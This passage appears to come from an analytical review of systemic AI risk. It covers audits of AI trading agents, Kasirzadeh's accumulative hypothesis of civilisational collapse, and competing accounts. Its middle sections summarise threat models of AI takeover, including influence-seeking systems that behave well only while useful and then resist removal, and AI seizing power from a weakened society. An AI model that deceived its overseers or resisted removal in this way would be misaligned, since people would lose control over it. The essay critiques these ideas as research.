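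Such an audit would have to separate shared mistakes from sensible agreement, as Ross and colleagues tried to do in their trading scenarios. It would also need well-chosen scenarios. If one scenario in 10,000 triggers a shared fault, an auditor picking scenarios at random would need to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Deliberately difficult cases, such as false reports, missing data and sudden jumps in volatility, would probably find more faults with far fewer tests.

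Asking each system for its decisions separately would still miss copying and feedback. Real trading records would not fully solve this problem because, as Nagaraj and Lee point out, a hidden shared fault, a fault that spreads, and agents' responses to one another can all look the same in aggregate data. Researchers could tell these apart by changing which agents can communicate or how strongly agents respond to one another. The simulations Breeden described could do this by repeating a scenario with and without information about other firms' trades.

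An audit's results would also go out of date when a supplier updated its model. If firms adjusted their agents to pass a published set of scenarios, the audit could make the agents more alike, so regulators would need to keep some scenarios secret and change them regularly. Nobody has yet shown that a good score would predict how the systems behave in a real crisis. Even so, these audits seem worth trying on a small scale, because they would measure something that firms' own tests leave out.

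### The case for relying on existing rules

Many existing safeguards work the same way whether a person or a program makes the decision. Falling prices trigger a market-wide halt, bank capital absorbs losses from any cause, and US brokers must block erroneous orders from both people and programs. Agents also have little direct influence on markets so far. Barr said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, and Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Detailed rules written now might address the wrong failures and make useful systems more expensive.

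Official concern about AI also covers more than the risk of agents acting alike. Reuters reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Their worries included cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. Supervisors already have rules for cybersecurity, lending and borrowing, so the 87% figure is weak evidence that they need new rules for agents.

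The main reply is that some existing rules depend on people more than they appear to. Breeden said that regulators had not built their frameworks with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a person to oversee every action was unlikely to be realistic. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on model risk also leaves a gap because it excludes generative and agentic AI.

The argument that existing rules are enough is therefore a stronger objection to new limits on trading or suppliers than to collecting more data. Limits impose costs immediately, and the case for them rests on models with invented parameters. A register of which firms use which AI models, and for which decisions, would cost much less. Without one, regulators could not easily tell when agents had moved from research to trading, or how many firms a faulty update would affect.

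## The claim that accumulated harms could end in civilisational collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative hypothesis" for the claim that harms from AI could build up across the economy, politics and the military until civilisation collapses and cannot recover. Financial regulators, by contrast, mostly plan for crises that eventually end. Part of the support for the hypothesis comes from failures of markets and power grids, most of which lasted minutes or days.

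### Two routes to an existential catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "existential risk" for possible outcomes in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential to thrive. Most writing on such risks from AI follows what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. The usual illustration is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use the materials in their bodies.

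Under the accumulative hypothesis, existential risks result from a build-up of "smaller, lower-severity disruptions". These gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". No single system has to be superintelligent or have harmful goals. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly. Of the four ways small risks can grow, the hypothesis relies most on eroding safety margins, followed by a cascade.

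She divides the process into four stages. It starts with a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. The effects propagate to systems that depend on that model. They are amplified when other systems build on the faulty output, or when feedback sends the disturbance around again. Finally, the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly.

Kasirzadeh compares propagation to a small trading error that triggers a chain of automated responses in financial markets, and to a power station failure that cascades through a grid. These analogies are good evidence that a local fault can spread quickly. They are much weaker evidence for the last stage, because abrupt changes are not always permanent. Prices recovered within the hour after the flash crash of 2010, and the areas that waited longest for power after the 2003 blackout had it back in four days. The analogies do not establish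 whether a collapsed society could recover as markets and grids can.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Household devices form networks that attackers can use against power grids. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

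Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while failing AI systems disrupt healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The collapse in this scenario depends heavily on the cyberattack. The hypothesis allows for a modest trigger, but blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To show that accumulation mattered, one would have to compare the effects of the same attack on a world without the earlier harms. Kasirzadeh presents the attack as the culmination of growing cyber threats, so AI helped make it possible, but somebody still chose to carry it out. The scenario therefore differs from failures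 in which every decision-maker was doing its ordinary job, and better-protected grids might prevent the collapse even if all the other harms remained.

The other crucial step in the scenario is from global disorder to permanent collapse. Much of the later destruction comes from wars, and Kasirzadeh does not explain why the survivors could not rebuild over the following decades, writing only that recovery would be extremely challenging and irreversible collapse a real possibility. That is reasonable for an illustration, but the most important part of the hypothesis still needs an argument.

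### Whether a connected world could recover

She considers a version of this problem, the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

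This reply explains why a modern collapse could spread further and faster, but not why it would last. The pandemic spread worldwide without causing a permanent collapse. Connections also carry help, such as vaccines, loans and spare parts. A stronger reply would be that when an earlier civilisation fell, others elsewhere kept their knowledge, crops and tools, whereas a global collapse might leave nobody outside it. That would make recovery slower and less certain, but not impossible, since some places would probably suffer less than others.

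The second objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how AI affects society and shows where monitoring is needed. She also calls for computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. But even if this picture is realistic, the hypothesis is not yet testable, because she leaves it to later work to determine where the critical thresholds lie. Without those thresholds, any period without a collapse is compatible with the hypothesis, since the harms might still be accumulating.

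### Other accounts of a gradual catastrophe

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) sets out a closely related argument that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact to do much more damage together than they would separately, and that the result will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Suppose a government can contain ten emergencies a year. It could handle seven cyberattacks caused by AI, or six industrial accidents, but if both happened in the same year, three emergencies would go uncontained.

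Bales is more specific than Kasirzadeh about how a society could lose the capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken the state. Frequent emergencies could use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people with private healthcare and gated homes would have less reason to fix public problems, and disinformation could stop everyone else from agreeing on what the problems are.

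The final catastrophe could be a physical collapse, a lasting dictatorship, or a world in which AI systems make the main decisions and nobody can take control back. A weakened society would also be less able to resist AI systems that tried to seize power. Bales aims only to show that the claim is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong. The interactions could also reduce harm, for example if a serious accident led to better regulation, so the argument includes no estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

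#### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which the economy might keep growing. It argues that governments and markets serve people partly because they need people in order to function. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI took over most of this work, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

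The usual remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in favour of more automation.

This account explains more clearly why the damage might be permanent. Even the worst past regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state with automated police and soldiers might not face that limit. But the argument holds only if AI replaces people in nearly all important work, including the security forces, and if voters and owners let this happen while they still have power. If people kept control of even a few essential functions, they could still bargain.

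#### Christiano's and Critch's scenarios

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), one of two earlier accounts by AI safety researchers, describes one ending as a "whimper" and another as a "bang". In the first, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints instead of preventing crimes. People keep correcting such measures until the system is too complex for them to understand, and they gradually lose their influence over society.

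In the second, training produces some AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that is useful to them. At a vulnerable moment, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems fail, and the disturbance pushes others into unfamiliar conditions, where they fail too. This resembles the end of Kasirzadeh's scenario, but Christiano says it differs from an ordinary accident because the influence-seeking systems would survive and people could probably not get rid of them. He also warns that if people succeed in fixing small failures, there could be no medium-sized one to alert them to the danger.

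Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that carries on in much the same way whichever agents perform its parts, as a war or an economy can. In one example, the "production web", competition pushes companies to automate and to trade with other automated companies, which make deals faster. Eventually the companies supply one another and have no commercial reason to protect human life. Kulveit and colleagues report that Critch has put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover of control at about 50%, which is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

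Companies would harm their own shareholders only if their AI systems did not serve those shareholders faithfully, or if competition were so fierce that any owner who held back would lose the business to someone who didn't.

| Account | What builds up | Why people could not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative hypothesis | Weakness in many connected systems | So much fails at once that nobody can repair it |
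| AI polycrisis | Demands on society's capacity to respond | A small elite or AI systems keep control |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replacement of people by AI | Institutions no longer need human cooperation |
| Christiano's "bang" | Dependence on AI systems that seek influence | Those systems survive and resist removal |
| Production web | Trade between automated companies | The companies no longer need workers or customers |

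In the last four accounts, something either actively blocks recovery or no longer depends on people. The accumulative hypothesis includes no such obstacle, so the damage alone must be large enough to make the collapse permanent. The hypothesis assumes less about what AI will be able to do, but it leaves more to explain about why nobody could rebuild.

### Slow adoption, adaptation and resistance

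The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known critics of such predictions. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. They explain that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In slides for a talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades. He says there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks "but we're on track".

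Part of their argument is that AI adoption is slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, explains that a new AI capability has little economic effect until companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and dealt with regulation. The surveys of financial firms are consistent with this, as only about a fifth had taken AI agents beyond a pilot. Slow adoption gives late adopters a chance to learn from others' mistakes.

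However, slow adoption is a better answer to the decisive hypothesis than to the accumulative one, which is about slow change. Extra time helps only if somebody notices the harm and has the power to stop it. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, continued for nearly five years after government lawyers first warned against it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, also argues that a slow change can still differ in kind from earlier ones.

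The other part of the argument is about resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one barrier, such as keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Suppose an attack has to get past three independent defences that each stop 80% of attempts. Then 0.8% of attacks succeed, and losing one defence raises that to only 4%. But if the same budget cuts weaken all three defences until each stops half of the attempts, 12.5% of attacks succeed, about 16 times the original rate. Resilience is therefore a strong objection to the accumulative hypothesis only if the defences stay independent and someone maintains them. The follow-up essay accepts the need for maintenance, since it urges policymakers to invest heavily in resilience.

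#### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat society as a passive victim, and that feedback in their scenarios only ever makes the risks worse. But people who dislike a technology's effects on them organise against it, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they demanded limits on AI. A single worldwide path to collapse is also unlikely because countries differ. The European Union's labour protections, for example, might soften job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere.

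The criticism is partly fair. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path with temporary recoveries and mentions that stabilising feedback could stop containing a crisis. But she doesn't say what the stabilising forces are or how strong they might be. When citizens resist in her analysis, governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but argue that automated security forces could defeat it.

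Resistance would not necessarily make society safer. Jedlička thinks it could lead to violent conflict between supporters and opponents of AI, which might halt the technology, entrench it or cause a different disaster. The objection makes a steady decline into collapse seem less likely, but it does not rule out a catastrophe.

### When damage would become permanent

A simple calculation shows what an irreversible collapse would require. Suppose a society has 100 units of working infrastructure, and five wear out every month. Repair crews need working roads, power and tools, so each month they can restore one unit for every ten still working, up to the original 100. Repairs therefore keep pace with wear only if at least 50 units are working. If a disaster leaves 60, the crews restore six in the first month, more than the five that wear out, and the society is back to normal after about 17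 months. If the disaster leaves 40, they restore only four in the first month, and after about 17 months nothing works.

Now suppose that years of smaller harms have reduced the repair rate from 10% to 7%. Nothing looks wrong before a disaster, because the crews can still easily replace the five units that wear out each month. But the dividing line has risen to about 71. A disaster that leaves 60 units used to be survivable, and now it ends in total collapse. This is probably the most defensible form of the accumulative hypothesis.

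The result depends on outside help and on how wear behaves. If outsiders restore three units a month, the dividing line drops from 71 to about 29. If wear is 5% of whatever still works, rather than a fixed amount, the society eventually recovers from any disaster that leaves something working, even at the lower repair rate. Real societies fall between fixed and proportional wear, because nobody needs to repair an abandoned office, but the survivors need about as much food per person as before.

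When a single sector fails, outsiders can nearly always help. The Federal Reserve could supply cash in October 1987 because the crash had not damaged its ability to do so, and most of the eastern North American grid still had power after the 2003 blackout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls the flash crash a historical precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders adopted automation over years and the market then fell within minutes. But the flash crash caused no deaths or loss of human autonomy, as Chin also notes, so it is a precedent only for the sudden failure and not for a permanent loss of control.

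Past recoveries are not completely reassuring either. If a global collapse had ever been irreversible, nobody would be here to record it, so the surviving record was bound to look encouraging. Jedlička warns against this survivorship bias, although he criticises the gradual scenarios. The bias makes past recoveries weaker evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger.

#### Signs that safety margins are eroding

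Better evidence could come from how quickly societies recover from ordinary shocks. In the example, a society that loses ten units recovers in the third month if the repair rate is 10%, but only in the seventh if it is 7%. The slowdown would be visible long before a disaster large enough to cause a collapse. Researchers could compare how long hospitals, power grids and payment systems take to recover from similar failures several years apart. They could also test whether staff can still run essential services with the AI switched off. Faster recovery as AI spread would count against the hypothesis.

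Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures of human influence, including the share of national income produced by AI, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking how complex laws become, since people cannot easily challenge rules they don't understand.

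These measures would need careful interpretation. Economic growth would be a poor guide, because output could rise while people lost influence over it. A fall in labour's share of income could result from weaker trade unions or higher rents as well as from automation. An AI that makes more decisions may be carrying out its owners' wishes well. A falling labour share would be more worrying if services also took longer to recover from outages and fewer people knew how to run them by hand.
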